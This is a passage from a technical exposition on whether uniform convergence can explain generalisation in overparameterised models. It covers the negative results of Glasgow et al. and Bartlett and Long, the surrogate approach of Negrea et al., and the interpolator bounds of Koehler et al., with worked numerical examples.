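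Gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum margin, but so slowly that people may stop it well before it gets close. Glasgow and colleagues show that a classifier that is a weighted sum of the training inputs generalises if its *average* margin is comparable to the maximum. Every example contributes some of $\mu$ to a sum of the vectors $y_ix_i$ with positive weights. Obtaining the pure-noise classifier would require removing $\mu$ from that sum, which gradient descent from $w=0$ cannot do.

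The failure occurs only in a limited range of sample sizes. With $d$ and $\sigma^2$ as in the example, the max-margin classifier predicts well once $n$ is several times $d\sigma^4=40$, and at $n=160$ its error is about 2%. The argument against uniform convergence no longer holds once $n$ reaches $d\sigma^2=2{,}000$, because the signal then contributes more than the noise to the training scores. Glasgow and colleagues find a similar range for a network with one hidden layer and activation $\max(0,t)^h$, where $1<h<2$. For the ordinary activation $\max(0,t)$, their two thresholds coincide, so there is no such range.

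### Bounds that depend only on the fitted weights

Bartlett and Long prove a different negative result, which applies however the bound was derived. They study the minimum-norm exact fit in linear regression with noisy labels, and consider bounds on the *excess error*, the amount by which the squared error exceeds the noise level. Their result covers any bound that depends only on the fitted weights, $n$ and $\delta$, holds for every distribution of a given scale, and does not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles.

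For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess error of the minimum-norm fit is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, yet for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same fitted weights. In one, we draw a list of 1,000 inputs and take every training and test example from it, with fresh label noise each time. A training sample of 1,000 contains about 368 of the inputs exactly once. At each of these, the fit reproduces one noisy label, so its expected squared error on a new label is twice the noise variance. These inputs alone give an excess error of at least 0.37 times the noise variance, so a valid bound must be at least that large.

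Merging the repeated inputs and averaging their labels leaves about 632 distinct examples and does not change the minimum-norm fit. Bartlett and Long construct a second distribution, with Gaussian inputs that never repeat, whose samples look exactly like these merged ones. The fit predicts well on this distribution because new inputs are rarely close enough to the training inputs for the memorised noise to matter. But the fitted weights are distributed as before, so the bound is just as large. The condition on doubling is needed because the first sample has 1,000 examples and the second about 632.

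This does not rule out bounds that use the sample itself, which would distinguish the two situations because only the first produces repeated inputs.

### Replacing the classifier with a simpler one

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept Nagarajan and Kolter's example but propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate. (Bazinet and colleagues later used surrogates to compute bounds for real networks.) For any surrogate $g$ of a trained predictor $h$, the expected generalisation gap of $h$ is

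$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(g)]+\mathbb E[\mathrm{err}_D(g)-\mathrm{err}_S(g)]+\mathbb E[\mathrm{err}_S(g)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)] .$$

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term. The surrogate may make more training errors than $h$, as long as it comes from a simpler class.

In linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use as their surrogate the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. Its squared error on the actual training labels is about the noise variance, close to its error on new data. They prove uniform convergence for these surrogates under the conditions for benign overfitting, although it fails for the original fits. They recover essentially the result of Bartlett and colleagues, and argue that its proof implicitly used the same surrogate.

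Their other example is a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the learned rule is correct everywhere except on the training inputs with every bit flipped. The surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with random bits. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, $k = 20$ gives a bound of about 1.4%. This bound is no longer vacuous, but it is still very loose because the true error is below $10^{-27}$.

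Negrea and colleagues analyse a surrogate instead of the linear classifier itself. The obvious surrogate would keep the classifier's signal weights and drop its noise weights. It makes no errors on this data, so the middle and last terms of the decomposition are zero, and the first term is the whole error of the original classifier. We would still have to calculate that error directly, as in the table for the million-dimensional example, and uniform convergence would have explained nothing. Negrea and colleagues point out that extreme choices of surrogate make the decomposition a tautology. How much uniform convergence explains depends on how much of the gap is in the middle term.

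### Considering only exact fits with small weights

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro suggested in 2020 that the bound should cover only predictors with zero training error. VC bounds for the realisable case have always had this restriction, but here the labels are noisy. The restriction removes Nagarajan and Kolter's difficulty because the classifier trained on $S$ does not fit $S'$, so the bound does not have to cover it when $S'$ is the sample.

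Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every $w$ of length at most $B$ that fits the sample exactly has squared error at most

$$(1+\gamma_n)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $\gamma_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows and $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector. This is essentially the square of the Rademacher term $BR/\sqrt n$. The leading constant has to be 1, because with a constant of 2 the bound would stay at twice the noise variance and could never show that the excess error vanishes. A sharper version leaves a few strong directions out of $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$, at the cost of a larger correction.

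The inputs considered earlier have ten directions of variance 100 and 100,000 weak directions whose variances add up to 1. Suppose that $n=1{,}000$, the noise variance is 1, and the true weight vector has length 0.1 and lies in a strong direction. The minimum-norm fit then has length about $0.1+\sqrt{1{,}000}=31.7$. The main term is about 1,000 if we include the strong directions, but if we leave them out it is $31.7^2/1{,}000$, or about 1.006, which is barely above the noise variance. The proved corrections are too large for a guarantee at this sample size, since they include $\sqrt{10/1{,}000}=0.1$ times a constant that may be as large as 66.

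The formula also covers other exact fits. Doubling the permitted length multiplies the main term by four. Koehler and colleagues regard this wider coverage as an advantage over the surrogate argument, which does not show that small weights are the reason for good predictions or give the worst error among other fits with small weights.

They also explain why their theorem does not conflict with Bartlett and Long's. The bounds that Bartlett and Long rule out cannot use the training error or the noise level. In the case with a fixed list of inputs, repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no weight vector has zero training error and a bound for exact fits does not apply.

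Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this approach goes. Yang, Bai and Mei studied it in 2021 for regression on random features. Glasgow and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such bounds are still loose for the minimum-norm fit. Koehler and colleagues interpreted the same work more cautiously in an earlier paper. They pointed out that Yang and colleagues allowed weight norms larger than the minimum by a constant factor, which by itself should raise the error by the square of that factor. The gap might vanish as the factor approaches 1.

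The same restriction on length appears to work in Glasgow and colleagues' example. We count a halfspace as an exact fit if every training score is at least 1. The length of $w$ is then at least 1 divided by its margin, so the minimum length is 0.577 for the max-margin classifier, 0.707 for the pure-noise classifier and 1.73 for the one with the signal reversed. If we fix the limit $B=0.583$ in advance, only halfspaces with at least 99% of the maximum margin remain. By the earlier approximations, all of them have errors of at most 0.014%. With $B=0.71$, the pure-noise classifier is also allowed, and the worst error is at least 50%.

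Glasgow and colleagues say their theorem is not based on uniform convergence, but Koehler and colleagues use that term for a statement of much the same form, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. Both results require the limit on the weights to be very close to the smallest possible, and both proofs use detailed assumptions about the input distribution. Koehler and colleagues expect their bound to extend beyond Gaussian inputs but describe applying the approach to deep networks as a challenge.
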